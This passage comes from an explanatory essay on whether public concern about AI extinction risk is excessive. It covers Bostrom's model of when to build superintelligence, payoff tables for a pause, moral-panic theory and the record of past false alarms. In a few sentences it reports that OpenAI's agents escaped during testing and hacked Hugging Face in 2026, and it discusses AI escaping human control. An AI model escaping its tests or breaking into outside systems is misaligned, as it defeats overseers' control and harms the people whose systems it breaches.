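- **Distant years count as much as the next one.** If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the 97% limit falls to about 44%. With a 50% risk and 1% annual progress, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 29 years instead of none.
- **One person in 40 dies each year.** This follows from treating 40 remaining years as a constant yearly risk, but it would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom himself cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of humanity. With 0.8% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years.
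- **Future generations don't count.** If all that matters is whether humanity survives, ordinary deaths are no longer a reason to hurry, and only other extinction risks are. At an invented 0.1% a year for those risks, the best delay in the same example would be 29 years.

Bostrom planned a second analysis from the standpoint of humanity's survival but set it aside, and he warns that his paper leaves out important factors. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) did weigh AI risk against other threats to humanity's survival. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, but Bostrom's model can justify far higher risks.

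Critics have also objected to the values in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Readers pointed out that people want things besides a long life, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. A footnote allows the risk of extinction to be read as the share of humanity expected to die. Another reader noted that under the paper's simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

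The two versions of Bostrom's case differ on when concern has gone too far. In the interview, the danger was that humanity would never build superintelligence, so a delay of 20 years might be harmless. The other version counts only people alive today, so every year of unnecessary delay is too much, because some of them die before superintelligence is built.

### Whether overshoot can be undone

A common reply is that too little caution is a more serious error than too much, because excessive caution can be reversed later and extinction is permanent. A payoff table can test this asymmetry argument, using invented values of 100 for a good future with superintelligence and 0 for extinction.

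| | AI would have been deadly | AI would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 0 | 100 |
| **Pause, then build safely** | 95 | 95 |
| **Pause and never build** | 10 | 10 |

A temporary pause loses five points because people die while they wait for cures. A pause that is certain to end is better than building now if the chance that AI would be deadly is above 5%. At Ruth's 5%, the two options are equally good.

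The required risk is higher if the pause might never end. How much higher depends on how good a future without superintelligence would be.

| Chance that the pause never ends | Required AI risk if that future is worth 10 | Required AI risk if it is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 7.5% |

The asymmetry argument therefore works well if the pause will almost certainly end, or if humanity could live well without superintelligence. It fails for moderate risks if the pause could easily become permanent and the future without AI would be bleak. The argument also depends on how much of the danger the pause removes. If the pause removed only half, the 5% in the top row would become 9.5%.

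Past restrictions on technology give mixed evidence about whether a pause would end. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, describes how the American government tried to restrict encryption software by imposing export controls and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the surveillance powers that grew after terrorists began using dynamite were more durable, and the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted for decades.

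Many AI users would resist a total ban. A ban on superintelligence alone might face less resistance because it wouldn't take away anything they already have.

A pause could also outlast its legal term. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong writer wolajacy argues that rapid progress depends on investors' confidence, which would be hard to restore after a pause, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter and perhaps to superintelligence never being built. But the field's earlier winters all ended, so the argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one.

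Bostrom describes a psychological way that delaying superintelligence could become permanent. The people in charge of launching it could decide "not yet" every year, as a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water can every minute. At each point, the decision-makers might also be people who are neither old nor ill and would personally gain from waiting a few more decades.

He thinks the origin of a pause affects how long it lasts. A company that delays a launch because it is ahead of its rivals has to decide again when they catch up. A moratorium designed by technical officials is more likely to end on time than one produced by a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. If he is right, campaigners who want a temporary pause have a reason to avoid creating that stigma, even though it might help them win one.

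The clearest irreversible harm from too much concern about AI is deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Suppose superintelligence would immediately end all deaths. About 62 million people would then die because of a one-year pause. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, because a 0.8% chance of killing everyone also amounts to about 62 million expected deaths. The real threshold is probably lower, since new treatments take time to test and distribute and some deaths are not medical.

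### Whether competition would prevent a permanent halt

Competition among AI companies and states is another reason to doubt that a pause in AI development would become permanent. If one country stopped, others could continue, which would give it a strong reason to start again. Bostrom accepts that competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He is more worried about a world with one dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over when to proceed.

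Supporters of a global pause face a dilemma. A strictly enforced treaty would do most to stop dangerous development, but it would also stop safe development everywhere. A weaker agreement probably wouldn't last forever, but development could move to secret programmes or less careful countries. Fear of AI could then do harm without stopping AI, if it drove out the most cautious developers first.

Enforcing a pause also has dangers. At a panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Bostrom's paper also lists a drift towards totalitarian control among the ways a pause could backfire. The danger depends partly on what inspectors need to monitor. Checking that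 a few very large data centres are idle is less intrusive than controlling every computer, but it may not be enough if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

### Why concern is not one dial

Bostrom's phrase "optimal level of concern" suggests that society could raise or lower its concern to a chosen level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that the best level depends on what people do with their concern. If governments have precise measures that work, modest concern may be enough to get them adopted. Reducing the risk by the same amount with only crude measures may take much more concern.

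Two countries where everyone is as worried as Ruth could respond very differently. Voters in one might demand independent tests of the most powerful models, while voters in the other demand a ban on AI in schools and hospitals but ignore the laboratories building the most powerful models. The second country would give up useful services and leave the risk of extinction almost unchanged. Its policies might do less damage if its voters worried less, but it would help more if they directed the same worry at the laboratories.

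Concern can also be too high in some of the five senses and too low in others. For example, the public could underestimate the chance of extinction and spend too little on safety research, yet demand a stricter ban than even a correct estimate would justify.

Bostrom's views are more detailed than the dial metaphor suggests. In the interview, he supported testing new models before release and more research on alignment. He also said people should ask which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, instead of whether a technology is good or bad. In his 2026 paper, he warns that calls for a pause could produce "safety theater", rules that add paperwork and delay useful products without reducing serious risks. The metaphor is still useful for his narrower worry about stigma, since a public that has turned against AI in general may not distinguish careful measures from crude ones.

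### If AI is a normal technology

Bostrom fears losing the benefits of superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor fear that policies designed to stop superintelligence will make more ordinary dangers worse. In their Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions will keep control of AI, as they have of other powerful technologies. AI's main dangers would then come from people using it, for example to launch cyberattacks, weaken democracy or increase inequality.

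Catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because more observation won't reveal whether it is going to happen.

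Narayanan and Kapoor see two incompatible strategies. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a few points of failure. Sharing powerful models widely would reduce that concentration and give defenders better tools, but it could be disastrous if a model could escape human control. A compromise between the two could fail to protect against either danger.

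The essay therefore recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Reporting AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers and defending hospitals against cyberattacks would help whether or not superintelligence is close. Other policies, such as releasing more powerful models openly, would help only if AI is a normal technology. These need more caution, and the essay advises governments to be ready to reverse them.

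In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan require stronger justification for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Nuclear controls had some chance of working because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, so they expect restrictions to cause only a few months' delay unless governments keep making them harsher.

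The payoff table scored a pause at 95 if AI was safe, which treats delay as the only harm. If the pause also entrenched a few companies or gave governments lasting powers over research, those effects would outlast it and lower the score. With a score of 80, no chance of a permanent halt, and AI just as safe afterwards, pausing would be better than building only if the risk from AI exceeded 20%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argued in 2025 that an unreliable system would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. This confidence in ordinary safeguards may be the weakest part of their case. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed that a test can itself cause harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through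 the economy once it exists.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also call for institutional reform and describe resilience as the most neglected defence. Their objection to drastic measures therefore doesn't require AI progress to be slow, although it still depends on society having time to adapt.

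### When no overshoot is in sight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly doom humanity. They want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If they are right, concern is far from excessive while companies are still racing to build superintelligence. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

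The payoff table shows why permanence worries them less. If AI has a 95% chance of being deadly, building it now is worth 5 points on average, while a permanent halt is worth 10, even assuming that a future without superintelligence would be bleak. Bostrom's simplest model gives the opposite answer at the same risk, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years, more than the 40 people would otherwise have. Both calculations use the same probability, so the disagreement here is about what a long life is worth and whether humanity's survival matters separately.

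Other experts want a pause even though they don't think doom is nearly certain. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. That probability would exceed every threshold in the payoff tables, even the one for a pause with a 50% chance of becoming permanent.

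Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks concern has already gone too far. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that its dominance of discussion was "very, very harmful" to technology, young people and whole countries. AI's low rank in Gallup's September poll suggests that the topic was more prominent in the news than among people's priorities. Jordan's judgment also depends on his low estimate of the danger. Someone who accepted Christiano's probabilities could agree that the discussion was upsetting young people and still want more of it.

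Under Christiano's proposed pause, companies would stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. In Mowshowitz's account, they would also wait until alignment was ready. Bostrom's objection applies less to this proposal than to a ban with no end date, but somebody would still have to decide when the conditions had been met. Companies can test their security by hiring people to attack it, but Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. A pause that waited for a reliable approach could therefore last much longer than its supporters expect.

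## Moral panic and the measurement of disproportion

Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a scare about people who supposedly threaten a society's values, in which the fear is greater than the danger warrants. Scholars increasingly apply the term to AI, and research on moral panics includes several tests for whether concern is out of proportion.

### From seaside fights to five features

The idea of a moral panic became famous through *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972), a study of the Mods and Rockers, two groups of young people who clashed at English seaside resorts in the early 1960s. Cohen showed how newspapers exaggerated the fights, predicted worse to come and turned the word "Mod" into a sign of danger. Editors, bishops and politicians condemned the groups, experts offered explanations, and Parliament tightened the law. Cohen called the people at the centre of such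 a scare "folk devils". Calling something a moral panic means that people exaggerated the problem, either in itself or compared with more serious ones, not that nothing happened.

Cohen described how a panic unfolds. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book first published in 1994, wanted criteria for recognising one. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, summarises their five features:

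- **Concern:** people become more worried about a group's behaviour, as polls, news coverage or lobbying can show.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
- **Disproportionality:** the concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

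Most of these could accompany a sensible reaction. If a murderer were at large in a small town, people would suddenly become worried, agree about the danger and hate the murderer, and they would calm down after an arrest. Only disproportionality makes a reaction a panic, so the concept of moral panic is useful only if someone can detect disproportionality. Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for it in four ways. In the table, the missing-children case comes from Critcher and the others come from Goode and Ben-Yehuda.

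| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated figures | Campaigners in the 1980s claimed that 1.5 million American children went missing each year, until the media attacked the credibility of such claims |
| Invented figures | US officials reported a 600% rise in human trafficking cases but could not document the numbers behind it |
| Neglect of equal or greater harms | "Road rage" attracted more public concern than drunk driving, though it killed a couple of dozen American motorists a year and drunk driving killed about 16,000 people |
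| Concern changes but the threat does not | Fear of violence in American schools grew while the violence declined |

### Whether anyone can measure disproportion

The criminologist Waddington objected in 1986 that sociologists were judging whether public alarm was proportionate without any criteria for doing so. He was criticizing *Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 book by Stuart Hall and colleagues, which described Britain's alarm about mugging in the early 1970s as a moral panic. Hall's team argued that official statistics showed no dramatic worsening of crime. Waddington replied that they had confused the rate of growth with the size of each increase.

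Suppose robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, and later from 3,000 to 4,000. The growth rate has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the later rise adds twice as many robberies. So even people with a complete count can disagree about whether the problem is getting worse. They can also disagree about what the count means. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) explains that Waddington also disputed the book's view of the right moral response to violent crime, a disagreement that statistics could not have settled.

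Cornwell and Linders went further in 2002, arguing that disproportionality has so many difficulties that it is "virtually useless" as a guide for analysis. They also argued that the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, a standard example of a moral panic, was proportionate to the threat.

Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, replied that Cornwell and Linders contradicted themselves, because if nobody can compare concern with harm, nobody can say that the concern about LSD was proportionate. This objection doesn't apply to a critic who claims only that the comparison is impossible, so Goode also tried to show that it is possible.

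Most of his evidence concerned false or inflated claims. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a study suggesting that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Newspapers also falsely reported that six young men on LSD had gone blind from staring at the sun. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. Alcohol, which did proven harm to unborn children and led some drinkers to believe they were invulnerable, caused no comparable outrage.

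Goode accepts that LSD could be harmful but claims that it aroused more fear and hostility than activities that did as much damage or more. This comparison requires only a ranking of harms and a ranking of reactions, not a formula for the correct amount of worry. But a mismatch between the rankings doesn't show which reaction was wrong. Americans may have worried too much about LSD, too little about alcohol, or both.

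The chromosome study and the blindness story are stronger evidence, because they were factual claims that anyone could check. Cohen gives a similar example. If about 200 people a year make bogus asylum claims, someone who says they are flooding the country is exaggerating. He concedes that statistics can't measure everything people react to, such as what an event symbolises.

### When the harm has not happened yet

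LSD already had users, so researchers could examine their chromosomes and reporters could ask how many had actually jumped off buildings. Extinction from AI would be a future event, so nobody can count its victims, which makes some of the four tests harder to apply than others.

The tests for exaggerated and invented figures still work, because people who warn about the future also make claims about the present. For example, anyone could check Common Dreams's claim about the average AI researcher and find that it overstated the typical answer. Catching such errors doesn't settle how large the danger is, since people can defend a true conclusion with a bad statistic.

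Comparing AI with other harms is much harder, because we can count deaths from road rage and drunk driving but can only estimate the probability of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about half the number that drunk driving was causing in the United States each year. At the 5% estimated by Ruth, the bookkeeper, the expected deaths equal 25,000 years of drunk-driving deaths at that rate. The comparison can therefore show that AI gets far too much attention or far too little, depending on the probability used.

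The test for a change in concern has a different problem, which is that new information can justify more concern about an unchanged danger. AI itself was no more dangerous the day after Coxon's resignation thread than the day before, so a jump in worry that week might look like a panic, but people had also learned that some of those building AI feared it could kill everyone. Over a longer period, the test suggests underreaction instead, since Pew's measure of concern stayed flat while AI advanced.

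Goode's reply therefore only partly works for a harm that hasn't happened. It can show that people are relying on bad evidence, but not how much concern good evidence would support. Cohen points out that projections can be scrutinized too. Critics can examine the steps in a forecast, such as how fast AI will improve or whether developers could shut down a system that misbehaves. This is useful, but critics will run into the same disagreements that divide forecasters.

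Without a count, the label also depends heavily on the sympathies of the person applying it. Garland notes that the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to meet every criterion for a moral panic, but when a journalist interviewed several leading scholars of moral panics six months later, all of them carefully avoided the term. One reason was that nobody knew how likely further attacks were. Garland thinks the main reason was ethical, in that the scholars didn't want to express scepticism when so many people were grieving.

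He also describes how the historian Philip Jenkins, after a decade of exposing exaggerated fears, planned a book to debunk alarm about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins's research convinced him that the problem was real and neglected. If he had relied on the resemblance to earlier panics instead of investigating, he would have published the wrong conclusion.

### Whether technological hazards fit the model at all

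The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that moral panics were giving way to a different kind of anxiety. He drew on the idea of a "risk society", one preoccupied with hazards that its own technology and industry produce, such as nuclear accidents. Moral panics usually concern the supposed failings of powerless groups. They are often local, authorities tend to steer them from above, and a remedy seems available. The newer anxieties are global, often spread from below, and involve scientific disputes that nobody can settle. Ungar thought the question of proportion didn't arise in the same way for these hazards, because they always lie partly in the future.

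Other sociologists think he distinguished the two kinds of anxiety too sharply. Sean Hier replied that they have much in common, and that a risk society would probably produce more moral panics. Garland observes that arguments about health and safety often turn into arguments about how people ought to live. Cohen would not call the scare over mad cow disease a moral panic, but he thinks the distinction disappears once people care more about the immorality of taking a risk than about its size. This happened quickly with AIDS, which many people treated as a judgment on gay men.

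Fear of extinction from AI mostly resembles the fears that Ungar distinguishes from moral panics. The danger is global, experts disagree about it, and no one has a proven remedy. But Coxon also accused two companies of wrongdoing when he said they were "gambling with our lives". The moral panic model can help analyse the public's anger at the companies, even if it can't measure the danger they may be creating.

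### The five features in autumn 2026

*Concern*, the feature that requires worry to rise, fits the news coverage better than the polls. Attention rose in September. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds the rise odd, because Coxon was a junior researcher and Bostrom, Hawking and others had given similar warnings for years. Answers to the few poll questions that pollsters repeated around that time changed very little, although none of the questions was about extinction.

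*Hostility* fits only loosely, because the alarm has no obvious folk devil. Cohen thought a successful panic needed a soft target with little power. That was one reason British police never became folk devils after an inquiry found institutional racism in their handling of the 1993 murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. AI companies are among the richest businesses in the world and can defend themselves.

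*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes anti-AI activists throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalising Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. It notes that it is often unclear which technology the protesters oppose, since their posters show everything from killer robots and surveillance cameras to statistics on chatbots' water use. It would therefore be a mistake to count all of this hostility as fear of extinction.

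Concern about AI risk meets the criterion of *consensus* only on a generous reading. Most Americans express some concern about human survival, but liberals are much more worried than conservatives. Experts disagree even more. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require agreement only within a sizeable part of society, and liberals would meet that requirement. Garland thinks such disputes are becoming less like the united condemnation of the Mods and Rockers and more like culture wars, in which each side has its own media and experts.

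Testing whether the alarm as a whole is disproportionate requires an estimate of the risk, but particular claims can be checked without one, as with the misreported average.

*Volatility* does not describe the steady concern that Pew has measured, and Cohen calls a permanent moral panic a contradiction in terms. The surge of September 2026 is too recent to judge. If it fades, people will have stopped talking about the danger, which would not show that the danger was imaginary.

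Goode offers a further list of clues that a panic may be under way. He presents them as grounds for suspicion, not as proof.

| Goode's clue | Verdict | The alarm of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atrocity stories that turn out to be false | Fails so far | OpenAI's agents really did hack Hugging Face, and colleagues supported Coxon's account of what insiders believe |
| Rhetoric at boiling point | Fits | A senator called the risk "scary as hell" |
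| Rare bad outcomes presented as typical | Cannot be tested | Nobody knows how often AI of the feared kind would cause extinction |
| Nobody looks for signs that terrible things are happening | Partly fits | Ball found little questioning of the insiders' claims, but researchers had been testing AI systems and surveying experts for years |
| Hyperbolic words | Fits | Headlines said that AI could "kill all humans" |
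| Politicians propose suspending constitutional guarantees | Fails so far | The best-known proposals were for a treaty and a slower pace |
| Activists attach their own causes | Partly fits | Protests combine many complaints, but some of the campaigns began before September |

The clues that fit best are about tone, which is an unreliable guide here because even a calm, accurate description of a 1% risk of extinction has to use words that sound hysterical. "Plague" exaggerates the effects of a drug that harms a small share of its users, but "kill all humans" is what extinction means. The clues about facts are more informative, and they suggest that the alarm over AI is better founded than the alarm over LSD was. The best-known incident behind the AI alarm happened, whereas the story about men who stared at the sun on LSD was invented.

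### Whether the alarm is advertising

The panics Cohen described came from people who wanted to suppress something. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic about AI is inverted, because the loudest warnings come from the executives, scientists and investors who are building it. They describe alarm as a form of marketing. A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also saying that the technology is immensely powerful and therefore valuable.

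Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a milder version of the argument. AI companies have spent enormous sums and need investors and customers to believe that their product is powerful enough to earn the money back. An AI capable of ending civilisation would presumably also be capable of routine office work. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, but he accepts that the risk may also be real.

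Sellers have profited from alarm before. Garland recounts how producers of acid house, a style of dance music, tried to provoke a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves to get free publicity for their records. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since young people may buy a record because it shocks their parents, but public fear of a piece of software gives a hospital or a bank little reason to buy it.

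The alarm could also benefit AI companies in ways unrelated to sales. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that it distracts from the industry's use of energy, water, labour and other people's data. It can also justify expensive licensing rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. If a company describes an accident as the work of a rogue AI, people may overlook the company's own security failures. Luccioni and LaCroix think this happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

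These arguments show that the companies have a motive, but not that they acted on it or that doing so worked. The claim about distraction is the easiest to test, and in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about AI catastrophe did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. The companies' paid advertising also does not seem to rely on fear. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs, with examples of AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters.

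Alarm can hurt the companies too. Most Americans now think slowing AI development would be good, which is a problem for a company about to sell shares to the public. A company might still judge that the publicity was worth it. But the theory that warnings are marketing has to rule something out. If warnings count as marketing because they make AI sound powerful, and promises to cure diseases count because they make it sound useful, then almost anything a company could say would confirm the theory.

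People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives. Coxon left his job. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Ball reports that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". The employees who called for tools to pace AI development were asking for something that could hurt their own companies. The fear also predates the chatbots it might help advertise. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

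This evidence makes deliberate deception by everyone involved very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about executives, who may repeat a sincere employee's warning because it is useful. The insiders could also be sincere but wrong. Ball thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. People who think AI will be extraordinarily powerful may also be more likely to join the companies building it, so a laboratory could be full of honest people who overestimate AI's power.

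### What a warning's origin can and cannot show

A fear can benefit the people who spread it and still be justified. A smoke alarm salesman profits from his customers' fear of fire, but his profit doesn't affect how likely a fire is. Dismissing a fear because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. Evidence that AI companies encouraged alarm about AI would explain why people are worried, but it wouldn't show whether the worry is justified.

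How much the warning should change someone's mind does depend on its source. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of extinction at 5% before she hears an insider's warning. She assumes that an honest insider would warn 80% of the time if AI were going to cause extinction and 20% of the time if it weren't. She also assumes that someone who was only selling AI would warn 80% of the time in either case. These invented percentages show how her trust in the speaker affects how much the warning should change her estimate.

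| What Ruth thinks of the insider | Chance of a warning if AI will cause extinction | Chance of a warning if it won't | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Equally likely to be honest or selling | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Certainly selling | 80% | 80% | 5% |

If Ruth learned that the insider was only trying to sell AI, she should go back to 5%, not to zero, because a worthless warning doesn't change the other evidence. She should go lower only if that evidence came from people with the same motive. Her 5% matches the median in the AI Impacts survey, which was not a company's sales pitch, even if some of the researchers work for AI companies. Superforecasters don't put the risk at zero either.

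Ruth can also trust some parts of a warning more than others. She has reason to discount a claim that AI will soon surpass every human when it comes from someone who profits from sales, because the claim makes the product look impressive. An admission that the company doesn't know how to control such a system does much less to promote it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence therefore deserves more trust than a boast about what its next model will do. Ruth has the same reason to be cautious when an executive promises that AI will be safe and cure every disease, since that promise also promotes the product.

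## The record of past warnings and campaigns

People have predicted the end of civilisation many times, and it has not happened. This record seems to offer a way to judge the alarm over AI without estimating the risk or guessing at anyone's motives. If nearly all earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong, this one probably is too.

### Doomsdays that never came

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, made this argument ten days after Coxon's thread. He had earlier worked with Stewart on the costs of counterterrorism, and he places AI at the end of a century of failed alarms:

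- **After the First World War,** the British prime minister and many others warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The fear came from chemical weapons, which armies almost never used in the Second World War.
- **After the Second World War,** the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of life was near, the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to keep getting worse.
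- **In 1979,** the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war. Three years later, the bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* said humanity would soon have to choose between nuclear disarmament and extinction.
- **Since the Cold War,** alarm has moved from Japan to China to terrorism.

Mueller thinks AI alarmists have learned from Morgenthau's mistake. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade can claim after ten safe years to have been 90% right.

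The failed predictions count heavily against people who claimed certainty, as Morgenthau did, but much less against someone who gives a 10% chance. If seven independent warnings each had a 10% chance of coming true, all seven would fail 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Even twenty would all fail 12% of the time. Mueller's list is therefore too short to show whether such warnings are baseless or deserve a probability of 10%.

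If something has failed to happen in all of *n* previous cases, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen in the next one as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After seven false alarms, the eighth would have an 11% chance of being right, and after a hundred, the next would have about a 1% chance. The rule favors alarmists because it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Still, a long run of failures can make a prediction improbable without making it negligible, and a 1% chance is high when the predicted outcome is extinction.

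Mueller's history should affect how much people trust warnings. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, would put the risk of AI causing extinction at 1% if nobody had warned her. She assumes that experts would raise an alarm 80% of the time if AI were going to cause extinction and 15% of the time if it weren't, so the alarm raises her estimate to about 5%. After reading Mueller, she changes the 15% to 40%, and her estimate falls to about 2%.

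Mueller also weakens his conclusion by approvingly quoting a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If so, the fear of nuclear war may be one reason it hasn't happened. *The Fate of the Earth* presented a choice, and governments have since dismantled most of the roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads that existed in the mid-1980s. The book may have exaggerated the urgency, but humanity's survival doesn't refute its warning.

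### What people feared from trains and electricity

A broader version of the argument is that people have always expected new technologies to end the world. At an earlier DealBook summit, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said this of everything from trains to electricity. People did fear those technologies, but mostly they feared harms much smaller than the end of the world.

| Technology | What people feared | Who feared it |
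|---|---|---|
| Railways | Speed and jolting would drive passengers insane | Doctors, in medical journals |
| Electricity | Overhead wires would electrocute people, as they did a New York lineman in 1889 | The public, and Thomas Edison, who was selling a rival system |
| Nuclear power stations | Accidents and radiation | Much of the public, more than most scientists |
| Large Hadron Collider | A black hole would swallow the Earth | A few members of the public, one of whom sued in 2008 |

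Only the last of these was a fear of human extinction, and physicists overwhelmingly rejected it. Probably no respected scientist ever expected trains to destroy humanity, since such a prediction would be famous. The alarm over AI is different because many leading specialists share it. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, and experts still consider them dangerous.

Critics also accuse AI safety advocates of raising false alarms about earlier AI models. They often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not extinction. A fairer example is a 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which proposed strict rules for models that might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Its threshold was so low that companies had already released models above it without disaster. The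 threshold was poorly chosen, but the report had not predicted that those models would cause a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass humans in five to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues that people who dismissed radical forecasts about AI missed chances to act on them. The tournament results described earlier also favour the forecasters who expected fast progress. But correctly predicting how quickly AI would improve is only weak evidence of being right that it will kill everyone.

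### Alarms that came too late

The European Environment Agency's history of missed alarms, *Late lessons from early warnings*, supports the opposite conclusion from Mueller's. Its first volume, published in 2001, examined how long governments took to act on dangers that someone had credibly identified. The delay was decades in many cases and more than a century in some. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 1999.

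All the cases in that volume were missed alarms. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such examples. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't real.

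| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

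The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

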